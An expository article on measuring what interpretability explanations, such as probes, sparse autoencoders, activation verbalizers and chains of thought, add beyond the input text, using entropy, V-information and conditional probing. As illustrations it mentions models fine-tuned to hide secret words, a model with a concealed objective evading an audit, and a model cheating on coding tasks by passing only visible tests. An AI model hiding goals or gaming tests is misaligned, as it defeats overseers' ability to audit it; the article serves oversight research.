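# Measuring what an explanation adds beyond what the input already determines

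## Four kinds of explanation and the input they may repeat

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines interpretability as the effort to understand what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Much of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It produces explanations, which can take the form of a score, a list of labels or a paragraph of English. An explanation can be accurate and still contain nothing beyond what a careful reader would get from the model's input text. Finding out whether a tool reveals something about the model itself therefore requires subtracting what the input already reveals. This is hard to do, and knowing how a language model turns text into numbers and back helps explain why.

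### From text to activations and back

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. An attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector at "Alice" can pick up something from the words "My name is" before it. A multi-layer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately, and often retrieves facts that the model learned in training. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. After layer ℓ, the vector at one position is therefore a sum:

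h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and a(k) and m(k) are the contributions of the attention module and the perceptron in layer k. The vector h(ℓ) at one token position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

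An activation depends only on the tokens up to that position and the model's weights, the parameters set by training. An explanation of an activation can therefore describe the text, which the researcher can read without any tool, or something the weights contributed, such as a recalled fact, an inference about the user or a plan for the next line. The model under study is the target model, and the text it has processed is its input, or transcript.

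### What each method delivers

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for one property. The researcher collects activations from texts with known labels and fits a weight for each number in the activation. The usual probe converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the property holds. Researchers used early probes to detect grammatical properties such as part of speech, and they use more recent ones to detect signs of behavior such as deception. They hope to learn whether the model represents the property and, if so, at which layer. A probe covers only the property the researcher chose in advance, so each new property needs new labels and a new probe.

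A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list of properties. It rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the activation has numbers, and training keeps all but a few of the weights at zero. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers or a language model look at the passages on which each feature is most active and write a label for what those passages have in common. The user sees a short list of labels for each token. For instance, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an AI agent the fifteen most active features at each position it selects. SAEs are attractive because they may surface concepts nobody thought to look for. But the labels deserve some suspicion because they are inferred from input text, and a label can describe those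 passages well without describing what the target model does with them.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as part of its prompt and writes text about it. Some verbalizers answer questions. Anthropic describes one such design, called an activation oracle. Researchers copy the target model and add the activation to the copy's internal vector at a placeholder token. They then train the copy to answer questions with known answers and to predict the text before or after the point where the activation was taken. A user can then ask it any question in plain English, such as which secret word a model has learned to withhold, or whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) has left a model with harmful tendencies.

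A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a verbalizer that takes no question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The first model's reward rises as the reconstruction error falls. The researchers hope to find beliefs that the target model does not state, such as a suspicion that it is being tested.

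A chain of thought is the reasoning that the target model writes out before its answer. Researchers can read it without access to the network's internals. Each token of the chain becomes input for the next, so the chain can shape the answer. By contrast, as Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, an NLA's description comes from a separate model after the fact and never influences what the target model does. Researchers read chains of thought to find the reasons behind an answer, or to catch a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. But a chain may omit the reason that mattered, or just paraphrase the question. To judge what a chain adds, researchers have to compare it with the prompt alone, since the full transcript already includes the chain.

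### Where Alice comes from

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with an input that contains the sentence "My name is Alice." A researcher passes an activation from the target model to a verbalizer and asks which country Alice comes from. The verbalizer answers "England". It could have reached this answer in several ways.

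The answer may come from the target model's knowledge, as the researcher hopes. Perhaps its developers trained it on biographies, including one of an Alice from Manchester. When the model processes the name, it retrieves the connection to Manchester and encodes it in the activation, and the verbalizer puts that connection into words.

The answer may also come from the input. Alice may have mentioned earlier in the conversation that she grew up in England, and the verbalizer recovers that remark from the activation. Researchers use the term text inversion for recovering the input from activations and answering from the recovered text. Activation oracles are prone to it because much of their training consists of predicting nearby words. The LessWrong post *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a case that is harder to spot. A model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, the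 text just before that point mentions modular arithmetic, and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. That answer may reflect the model's internal state, or the oracle may have only added "uncertain" to the nearby phrase.

The verbalizer may instead be guessing. Its own training may lead it to associate the name Alice with England, and the researcher's question already supplies the name, so it could give the same answer while ignoring the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this worry about direct questions in general, since a question gives the verbalizer a cue from which to build a plausible answer. An NLA receives no such cue, but it can still confabulate, producing fluent content that neither the input nor the activation supports.

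These routes can mix. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents various properties of a user but never combines them to infer that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might make that inference itself. Its explanation would then misdescribe the target model, even though every property it relied on came from the activation.

The answer "England" looks the same however it arose. To find out how it arose, the researcher has to change something, for instance by training the target model to associate Alice with Peru while leaving the verbalizer unchanged, and then check whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues base their experiments with invented people on this idea.

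### Truth, presence and addition

People discussing such an answer often conflate three questions: whether the explanation is true, whether the activation contains the information, and whether the explanation adds anything beyond the input.

We can't assess whether an explanation is true until we know what it is about. "Alice comes from England" may be true of Alice but false as an account of the target model, which may have no information about her. If the model learned from a mistaken biography that Alice is Peruvian, a verbalizer that outputs "Peru" is right about the model but wrong about Alice. Denamganaï sorts truths by whether they are settled by the conversation, the activation, or the entire forward pass, including whatever the model plans or intends. An outsider can check only the first kind by reading, but most of what an auditor wants to know concerns the computation. Karvonen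 and colleagues start from the same difficulty when they study explanations of behavior, since the true causes are usually unknown and nobody can check an explanation against them.

Information is present in an activation if one could extract it from the vector. A lucky guess about Alice's country is true even if the activation contains nothing about it. An activation can also contain a concept that the verbalizer leaves out, so *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) separates what a probe can decode from what an oracle puts into words. Finding information in an activation does not show where it came from. The activation at "Alice" very likely encodes the name, and it does so because the name is in the input.

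Addition concerns the reader. "The user's name is Alice" can be true, and present in the activation, and still useless to someone who has the transcript open. How much an explanation adds also depends on what that person can already work out. If Alice wrote that she grew up in Leeds, "England" adds nothing for a reader who knows where Leeds is, and something for a reader who does not. Added information is therefore what an explanation lets a given reader predict that the same reader could not predict from the input alone. (How far this dependence on the reader goes is a question for information theory, because the weights and the input together fix the activation.)

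### The text-only baseline and privileged information

A text-only baseline controls for the reader's own ability. In this baseline, a reader answers the same question after seeing the input but neither the activation nor the explanation. If that reader does just as well, the test gives no reason to think that the explanation added anything.

Researchers build this comparison in two ways. Li and colleagues replace the activation with the input text. They give the text and the question to a language model of the same type as the verbalizer, then compare its accuracy with that of the verbalizer working from activations. This shows whether a task requires access to the target model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues instead add a source of evidence. One predictor sees only the transcript, a second can also query an interpretability tool, and the gap between their scores measures the tool's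 contribution. The second method is closer to an auditor's position, because an auditor who has the tool normally has the transcript too. With either method, the tool will look better than it is if the baseline reader is less capable than the reader using the explanation, or sees only part of the input.

Privileged information is a stricter notion. Li and colleagues take the term from the philosopher William Alston, who in 1971 discussed knowledge of an agent's state that others cannot observe directly. For a language model, they count information as privileged when inspecting internal states can reveal it but black-box access, such as prompting, cannot. Suppose again that the target model has learned to connect Alice with Peru. The sentence "My name is Alice" does not reveal this, so a verbalizer that outputs "Peru" has added to the input. But if the researcher could have got the same answer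 by asking the target model where Alice comes from, the information was not privileged. It would be privileged if the model had also learned to conceal the connection no matter how the researcher asked.

Barez and colleagues use the similar phrase "privileged access hypothesis" for a different claim, that a model used to interpret itself can access internal variables that behavioral analysis from outside cannot reliably recover. They find evidence on both sides and advise caution.

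### When restating the input is a failure

What an explanation adds to the input matters most when a tool is meant to reveal hidden knowledge, goals or causes. For example, a multiple-choice prompt might include a hint in favor of B, and the model might then answer B. The transcript shows the hint and the answer, but not whether the hint caused the answer. The explanation "the user suggests B" repeats the prompt, while "without the hint, the answer would have been C" is a claim about the model that a researcher can test by removing the hint and running the model again. Whether the hint caused the answer is a processing-level fact, meaning a fact about what the target model computes, knows or would do that the input text alone does not determine.

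A verbalizer that restates the input can falsely reassure an auditor looking for hidden goals. If a model with a concealed objective is holding an ordinary conversation about tax returns, the verbalizer will produce an accurate paragraph about tax returns, and it will produce much the same paragraph for a harmless model. The auditor may take that accuracy as evidence that the tool reveals what is happening inside the model, and so be reassured when the paragraph mentions nothing sinister, even though it contains no information about the objective.

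Restating the input does no harm for other purposes. A probe reuses numbers that the target model computes anyway and costs almost nothing to run, so a company may reasonably prefer it to a second language model that reads every conversation, even if both would flag the same conversations. Developers can also compare verbalizers using questions that can be answered from the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this to track an NLA during training, and they acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on the same questions.

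Sometimes an explanation is meant to restate the input. An engineer may want to check whether the activation at the end of a long document still carries a name from the first line. If a verbalizer can recover the name from the activation alone, with no cue to guess it from, the model has retained it. Li and colleagues grant that existing verbalizer tests are useful for this. Such tests can show whether processing has removed information about the input, but not whether the target model has added knowledge of its own.

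## Deciding what an explanation could add

Anyone testing an explanation should first work out which facts the input leaves open. Information theory can measure how much remains open. It also implies that a reader who knew the target model's weights and had unlimited computing power would learn nothing from an activation, because they could compute it from the input. Explanations can therefore help only readers who lack the weights or unlimited computing power, or in experiments that break the assumptions behind this result.

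### Measuring what remains open

Let Y stand for the fact in question, and let p(y) be the probability of each possible answer. The entropy of Y measures how uncertain the answer is, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among 20 equally likely words has 4.3 bits, and a question whose answer is "yes" nine times in ten has only 0.47. The conditional entropy H(Y | T) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after a reader has seen the input T. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how much the input reveals about the fact:

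I(Y; T) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

Conditional mutual information applies the same idea to a reader who already has the input and then receives an explanation Z:

I(Y; Z | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, Z)

This is the added information for an ideal reader, and it can never exceed H(Y | T), the uncertainty that the input left.

Suppose a researcher uses the multiple-choice prompts with a hint in favor of B and collects many cases in which the model answered B, and that the hint caused the answer in half of them. A reader who knows only this has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the hint caused a given answer. If half the questions are hard and half are easy, and the hint caused the answer in 90% of the hard cases and 10% of the easy ones, a reader who can tell hard questions from easy ones has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A verbalizer that names the hint as the cause on every hard question and never on an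 easy one would be right 90% of the time but add 0 bits, because that reader could make the same guesses from the difficulty alone.

The last tool needed here is the data-processing inequality. For any function f,

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processing X can lose information about Y but cannot create it. A summary of a letter may leave out information about the writer, but any such information in the summary was already in the letter. This also holds when the processing involves random choices, as long as those choices have nothing to do with Y.

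### Why a perfect reader gains nothing

Write θ for the weights and T for the text up to the activation's position. Then h = f(θ, T), and nothing in f is random. A reader who has both θ and T can run the model and obtain h, so receiving h as well changes nothing:

I(Y; h | θ, T) = H(Y | θ, T) − H(Y | θ, T, h) = 0

Probes, SAEs and verbalizers all work from h, so by the data-processing inequality their output also adds no information about Y beyond what the input already determines. This assumes the tool uses no information about Y from other sources, such as an association between the name Alice and England that a verbalizer learned in its own training.

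Activations also preserve the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in language models of the standard design, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They then compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. Their algorithm recovers a prompt one token at a time, running the model on candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour for trying tokens in random order.

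The algorithm needs the activations at every position. The last activation alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the observation that only one text fits the activations and that the hard part is computing it. So when a verbalizer repeats the input, it reports information that the activations were certain to contain.

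An explanation adds nothing to what the text already determines when four conditions hold: the reader can carry out any computation, the reader knows the model's weights, the activation is the one the model computed from the text, and nothing the reader wants to predict depends on chance. If any of these conditions fails, an explanation can add something.

### When the reader has limited computation

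Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reached a similar result while studying how much BERT, an early language model from Google, encodes about grammar. They assumed that no two sentences give the same vectors. One could then, in principle, turn the vectors R back into the sentence T. Let Y be a word's part of speech. Applying the data-processing inequality in both directions gives

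I(Y; T) ≥ I(Y; R) ≥ I(Y; T)

so the two quantities are equal, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language and nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how far real probes are from perfect. In theory, a vector that reflects the whole sentence cannot contain less information about a word's part of speech than a fixed vector for the word alone. Yet for Turkish, their probes extracted 0.13 bits less from BERT than from fastText, which gives every word a fixed vector. They extracted more from BERT in only five of the eleven languages. The researchers attributed the negative differences to finite training data and called for a formal account of how easily a probe can extract information.

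Several replies followed. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended a distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy, between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns the task itself. They wrote a probe's loss as

loss = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + the probe's own error

A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. This affects how probe scores should be interpreted, but it doesn't change the equality between sentence and vectors.

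Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) instead argued in *Conditional probing* that probing should not estimate mutual information. A unique integer assigned to each sentence would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but nobody would find it as useful. Likewise, an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the decrypted version, but only someone who can break the encryption could use that information.

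A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the framework in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, replacing the ideal reader with a learner who has seen a limited amount of data. Processing the input can help such a learner, and extra information can hurt it. With very little training data, their learners predicted grammatical labels worse from BERT's vectors than from the overall frequencies of the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed measuring the effort needed to extract a label as well as the final accuracy.

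*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version of this idea. It restricts the reader to a stated family of predictors and measures how much a source helps the best predictor in that family. Decrypting a message then creates usable information, because a reader who can't break the code predicts better from the plain text. If the family includes every possible predictor, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds again. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about learning from data. The game-playing program AlphaZero developed superhuman strategies from only the rules of its games and a simple learning procedure. Classical theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing, which doesn't account for the strategies it gained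 through computation.

For anyone testing explanations, the replies are more useful than the original result, because every real reader is limited. Suppose a transcript contains 2,000 lines of code with one subtle bug, the target model has detected the bug, and a verbalizer reports it. The text determines whether the bug exists, but the report still helps a reader who has ten minutes and may not find it alone. This gain shrinks as the reader improves. It also doesn't show that the target model found the bug, because the verbalizer may have found it through text inversion.

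### When the reader does not know the weights

Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a model, one to hide the secret word "smile" and the other to hide "dance". A researcher flips a coin to choose a copy and gives it the prompt "Write a haiku about autumn", which she would have used with either copy. Let Y be the secret word of the chosen copy. Both words are equally likely, so the entropy H(Y) is 1 bit.

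The prompt is the same either way, so it reveals nothing about the secret:

I(Y; T) = 0 bits

The activation can differ between the copies, because they have different weights. If it does, a reader who knows which activation belongs to which copy can identify the secret:

I(Y; h | T) = 1 bit

Now give the reader the weights of the chosen copy. An ideal reader can work out the secret from those, so no uncertainty remains for the activation to remove:

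I(Y; h | θ, T) = 0 bits

The middle value is a maximum. If fine-tuning changed only the last few layers, activations from earlier layers are identical in the two copies and carry 0 bits. An explanation may also lose some of what the activation carries. A verbalizer that names the correct word 90% of the time for each copy adds 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Knowing the weights here means being able to extract what they determine, as well as having the file. An auditor at the company that trained the model can load every weight without knowing the secret word. Formally, the weights determine the word, but the auditor lacks the computation needed to extract it from billions of numbers. An outside auditor who receives activations but no weights lacks the information itself. The same verbalizer could help both auditors.

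Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a real version of this case in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a different secret word without ever stating it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data. A second language model that saw only the hints guessed the secret of 95% of the copies at least once in ten attempts. The researchers also tried the logit lens, which applies the target model's final step to an activation from a middle layer and lists the tokens it favors. It found the secret of 35% of the copies with one guess per attempt, and 75% with five. Whether the logit lens appears to add anything depends on the baseline, because the prompt alone reveals nothing about the secret, while the prompt and replies together nearly determine it.

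Holding the text constant across models avoids this problem, because any difference between their activations must then come from the weights. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the activations of a base model and of 21 secret-word copies into regions of similar vectors, and matched the regions through the texts that produced them. In 19 copies, this revealed regions that were absent from the base model and whose associated tokens related to the secret. However, Rumbelow knew the secrets when judging whether the tokens were related, so the 19 cases don't show that an auditor without that knowledge would have found the secrets.

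### When the experimenter changes the activation

A researcher can also break the link between text and activation on purpose. Suppose she leaves the prompt alone, flips a coin and adds one of two vectors to the activation, one associated with the ocean and the other with bread. The altered activation is

h′ = f(θ, T) + V

where V is the vector she added. The coin has no connection to the prompt or the weights, so neither reveals anything about V. But anyone who has the weights, the prompt and h′ can compute f(θ, T) and subtract it:

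I(V; h′ | θ, T) = 1 bit

When a researcher adds a vector to an activation, even the perfect reader of the prompt learns something from the activation. If a verbalizer outputs "ocean" when she adds the ocean vector and "bread" when she adds the bread vector, it can't have taken the answer from the prompt. She also knows the correct answer, which she rarely does for activations she hasn't changed.

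This kind of test shows that the verbalizer responds to the activation, but a strong artificial vector may be much easier to describe than a faint trace of a plan. The explanation also adds nothing for a reader who saw the result of the coin flip, or for an auditor who only wants to know what the model was doing before the researcher interfered.

### When the output involves random sampling

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of its attempts at a coding task, by writing code that passes only the visible tests. A perfect reader with the prompt and the weights can calculate the 30% exactly but can't tell which attempts those will be, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty per attempt. If the model first writes a chain of thought that reveals whether it will cheat, reading it can remove all of that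 uncertainty.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a limit on how much a chain Z can help someone predict a property Y of the output. Let X be the prompt, and let δ be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the chain, minus the accuracy of the best monitor that reads only the prompt. Then

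0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

If the chain adds 0.02 bits of information beyond the prompt, a monitor's accuracy can't rise by more than 20 percentage points, and if the chain adds nothing, accuracy can't rise at all. The limit is loose when the chain is informative. For the 0.88 bits above, it exceeds 100 percentage points. The limit also assumes an ideal monitor, and a real one may miss information that the chain contains.

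Randomness helps chains of thought add information beyond the input much more than it helps tools that read activations. Activations from before a random draw can't reveal its outcome, and although later activations depend on the drawn tokens, a reader with the full transcript can already see those tokens.

### Facts that the transcript settles

Whether any of this matters in a given test depends on the kind of fact. Denamganaï gives exact definitions for the distinction between truths about the conversation, the activation and the forward pass. Let π be a forward pass, meaning the weights, the input and the computation that the model performs on it. Three sets of statements matter:

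- A_proc(π) contains every statement that is true of the forward pass as a whole.
- A_input(π) contains the statements whose truth the transcript alone settles, such as "the user asks about trademark compliance".
- A_h(h) contains the statements that the activation settles.

Denamganaï defines "settles" for any kind of evidence X, whether it is a transcript, an activation or a probe's score. Evidence x settles a statement if the statement is true of every forward pass that would have produced x:

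A_X(x) = ⋂ { A_proc(π′) : X(π′) = x }

In the two-secrets case, both copies are compatible with the haiku prompt. "The secret is smile" is true of only one of them, so we can't tell from the prompt alone whether the statement is true. We can tell from the observed activation if only one of the copies could have produced it.

Extra evidence never reduces the set of statements a reader can settle. Adding a tool to the transcript can therefore give someone an advantage over an equally capable ideal reader of the transcript alone, but only on statements outside A_input, which are the processing-level facts. A single activation may not settle these facts either, because the next layer also draws on activations at earlier positions in the text, and the model's answer can depend on information found only there. Collecting activations from more positions raises the limit on what a reader could learn.

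Denamganaï also notes that an activation need not determine everything in its own input. This is compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts give different activations, because the proof holds the weights fixed, while Denamganaï's definition lets them vary. Two models with different weights could produce the same activation from different texts.

For facts that the transcript settles, Denamganaï proves that the transcript is a ceiling. Suppose Y = g(T), so that the text determines the answer, and suppose the weights are independent of the conversation. Then an explanation Z of the activation h satisfies

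(i) I(Y; Z | T) = 0

(ii) I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y)

For (i), T determines Y, so H(Y | T) = 0, and the explanation can't reduce an uncertainty of zero. For (ii), the verbalizer works only from h, so the data-processing inequality gives I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h). The activation h depends on Y only through the text T, so the same inequality gives I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T). Finally, I(Y; T) = H(Y) − H(Y | T) = H(Y), so the transcript already removes all the uncertainty about Y. No source can remove more than that, so the ceiling holds even without the assumption about the weights.

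As Denamganaï acknowledges, these limits apply to the information a text contains, not to what a particular person can extract from it. Like a good search engine, a two-sentence explanation may well help someone who has an hour to answer a question from a 300-page transcript, even if the transcript contains the answer.

### Setting up the test

Four decisions turn this into a procedure. The hint in favor of B serves as an example.

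1. Name the fact as a question with a checkable answer. "Would the model have chosen B without the hint?" qualifies, because a second run answers it. "Does the prompt contain a hint?" does not test for insight, because the transcript settles it.
2. Name the reader, including any limits on time or computing power. The same reader must answer with and without the explanation.
3. List what the reader already has. This includes the prompt, the model's replies, any chain of thought, the weights, permission to question the model, and background knowledge such as a list of possible secrets. If the reader can judge the difficulty of each question, the baseline should include that judgment. A baseline reader who is already right 98% of the time leaves the tool almost nothing to add.
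4. Name the source of the remaining uncertainty. An auditor who can't rerun the model without the hint may not know how the model's weights respond to hints, or may be unable to work out the effect from them. If the reader has enough computing power, knows the weights, and faces neither an altered activation nor a random draw, the expected gain is zero. A positive result then points to a mistake in the test, such as a baseline reader who saw only part of the transcript.

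## Measuring usable information beyond a baseline

Once a researcher has chosen a fact to predict, a reader, and what that reader already has, she can measure what an explanation adds by how much it reduces the reader's error in predicting the fact. Usable information, or V-information, measures this reduction for a specified set of predictors rather than an ideal reader. Its conditional version excludes whatever the same predictors could extract from a baseline, such as the input text.

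### Prediction loss with and without a source

Xu and colleagues start from a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. A predictor receives either nothing or a source R, such as an activation or an explanation, and assigns a probability to every possible answer. Its loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct answer, so a probability of 80% gives a loss of 0.32 bits, 50% gives 1 bit and 1% gives 6.6 bits.

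The predictive entropy H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve. Let f be a predictor in V, y the correct answer, r the source's value for one example, and ∅ the absence of a source. Then

H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y)

H_V(Y | R) = lowest average of −log₂ f[r](y)

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

The last line defines V-information. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the best prediction without a source has a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear classifier on an activation reduces the loss to 0.6 bits, the activation has 0.4 bits of usable information for linear classifiers.

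The family of predictors must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family can make a certain prediction after seeing a source, the family must also include a predictor that makes the same prediction regardless of the source. Linear classifiers meet this condition because their weights on a source can be zero. Adding a source therefore can't make the best predictor in the family worse, so V-information can't be negative. It is zero when the source and the answer are independent.

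For numerical answers, if the predictors are linear and treat their errors as normally distributed with a fixed spread, V-information equals the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of the variance that a linear regression explains. A gain in R² therefore measures the gain in usable information on a different scale.

### Why separate scores can mislead

Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to readers with several sources. For a baseline B,

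I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

The first term is the loss of the best predictor that has only the baseline B, and the second is the loss of the best predictor that has both B and R. If B is the transcript and R is an explanation, the difference is the information the explanation adds for readers in V.

Many studies instead score one predictor on R, score another on B, and subtract:

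I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y)

To see the difference, suppose Y consists of two independent fair bits and the baseline reveals the first. The table gives both methods' results, in bits, for four possible sources, assuming that predictors in V can read off any bit they receive.

| What R reveals | Separate scores, subtracted | Conditional V-information |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second bit | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
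| Only the first bit | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Both bits | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Neither bit | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

A source that supplies exactly the missing bit gets the same score by subtraction as one that repeats the baseline. The definitions explain why:

I_V(R → Y | B) = [I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y)] + I_V(B → Y | R)

The last term is the information the baseline would add for a reader who already had R. It is never negative, so subtracting the baseline's separate score from R's gives a lower bound on the information R adds to the baseline. A positive difference is evidence that R adds something, but a difference of zero or less does not show whether it does.

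Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied the conditional measure to online posts that people had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. For BERT, the full text of a post contained 0.724 bits of usable information about its label, and a list of 50 potentially offensive words contained 0.490 bits. To test whether these words were useful only because they made a post sound negative, the researchers used the post's sentiment as the baseline. The words still added 0.482 bits, so sentiment accounted for almost none of their usefulness.

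The limits of separate scores also affect recent work on whether language models plan ahead. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 500 stories each. Another language model split the stories into events and labeled each event by whether it changed a character's state of mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes predicted the types of later events from the activations at the end of each event. Other classifiers predicted the same types from embeddings of the story so far, which are vectors computed from the text by a separate model.

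The probes beat simple base rates for at least four events ahead, but they beat both main text classifiers only for the next event, by 0.041 to 0.090 in average precision (maximum 1). This is evidence that activations add information about the next event beyond what the classifiers' text embeddings provide. The comparison doesn't rule out that activations also add information about later events, because activations and text might each help with different cases. Testing this would require a classifier that receives both.

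### Scores for single examples

An average can hide the cases in which an explanation helps most. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore define pointwise V-information, which compares two predictors on one example:

PVI(r → y) = log₂ g′[r](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g is the best predictor in V without the source and g′ is the best with it. The same subtraction works with a baseline b:

PVI(r → y | b) = log₂ g′[b, r](y) − log₂ g[b](y)

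In the example with a hint toward answer B, suppose a reader of the transcript assigns 50% probability to the correct answer about the hint's effect. If an explanation raises that to 80%, it contributes 0.68 bits in this case. If it lowers the probability to 25%, it contributes −1 bit. The value for a single case can be negative even though the true average can't, because a source that helps overall may still mislead the reader in some cases.

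Examples with strongly negative values are often worth reading individually. In a dataset of sentences labeled for grammaticality, "Cynthia chewed" scored −3.5 bits, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that its "ungrammatical" label was probably wrong. An auditor could similarly use the lowest scores to find explanations that misled the reader.

These scores are less reliable when there is little information to measure. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, different models' scores for the same examples correlated above 0.80. On the grammaticality data, which contained less usable information, they correlated between 0.40 and 0.65. So if a tool adds only a few hundredths of a bit on average, a list of its best and worst cases may be mostly noise.

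### Conditional probing, step by step

Conditional probing estimates conditional V-information by training two predictors. Hewitt and colleagues' procedure works as follows:

1. Choose the property, the baseline B, the representation R and the family of probes, and set some examples aside for testing.
2. Train the first probe on the baseline followed by zeros, [B; 0].
3. Train a second probe of the same kind on the baseline followed by the representation, [B; R].
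4. Compute each probe's average loss on the held-out examples, and subtract the second loss from the first.

The zeros stand in for the missing representation and keep both probes' inputs the same length. Any other constant would work. If the baseline and the explanation are both text, the researcher can join them and give the combined text to a language model instead.

Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo and RoBERTa-base, two language models from 2018 and 2019. Their baseline was each model's first layer, which assigns vectors to words without using the surrounding sentence. They used linear classifiers as probes to predict five properties of English text: coarse part of speech, fine-grained part of speech, a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, named entities such as people and places, and the sentiment of a sentence.

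The motivation was an earlier finding that ELMo's second contextual layer contains less information about grammar than its first. A word like "record" can be a noun or a verb, but most words have one usual part of speech, so knowing the word goes a long way. If later layers merely make the word itself harder to identify, a probe's score falls even when the layers keep everything they learned from context. The results for ELMo, in bits, were:

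| Property | Separate scores: layer 1 | Separate scores: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Information about coarse part of speech drops by a fifth between the layers when measured with separate scores, but by only about a tenth with the conditional measure. In RoBERTa-base, which has twelve contextual layers, separate scores for part of speech also declined in the later layers, but the conditional scores showed that information absent from the first layer remained usable much deeper in the network. Conditional scoring also narrowed the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it didn't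 change the patterns for named entities and sentiment.

In the sentiment row, the layer 1 estimate of conditional V-information is 0.17 bits, while the difference between the separate scores is 0.18. Conditional V-information can't be smaller than that difference, so the estimates aren't precise enough to interpret gaps of about a hundredth of a bit in this table.

This experiment measured what later layers add beyond a word's identity, but not what they add beyond the whole sentence, which a human reader could read directly.

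### Choosing a baseline

The meaning of a gain depends on the baseline. If the baseline is word identity, a gain shows that the model has used context. A gain over a capable reader with the full text shows that an activation or explanation gives that reader useful information the reader did not get from the text alone.

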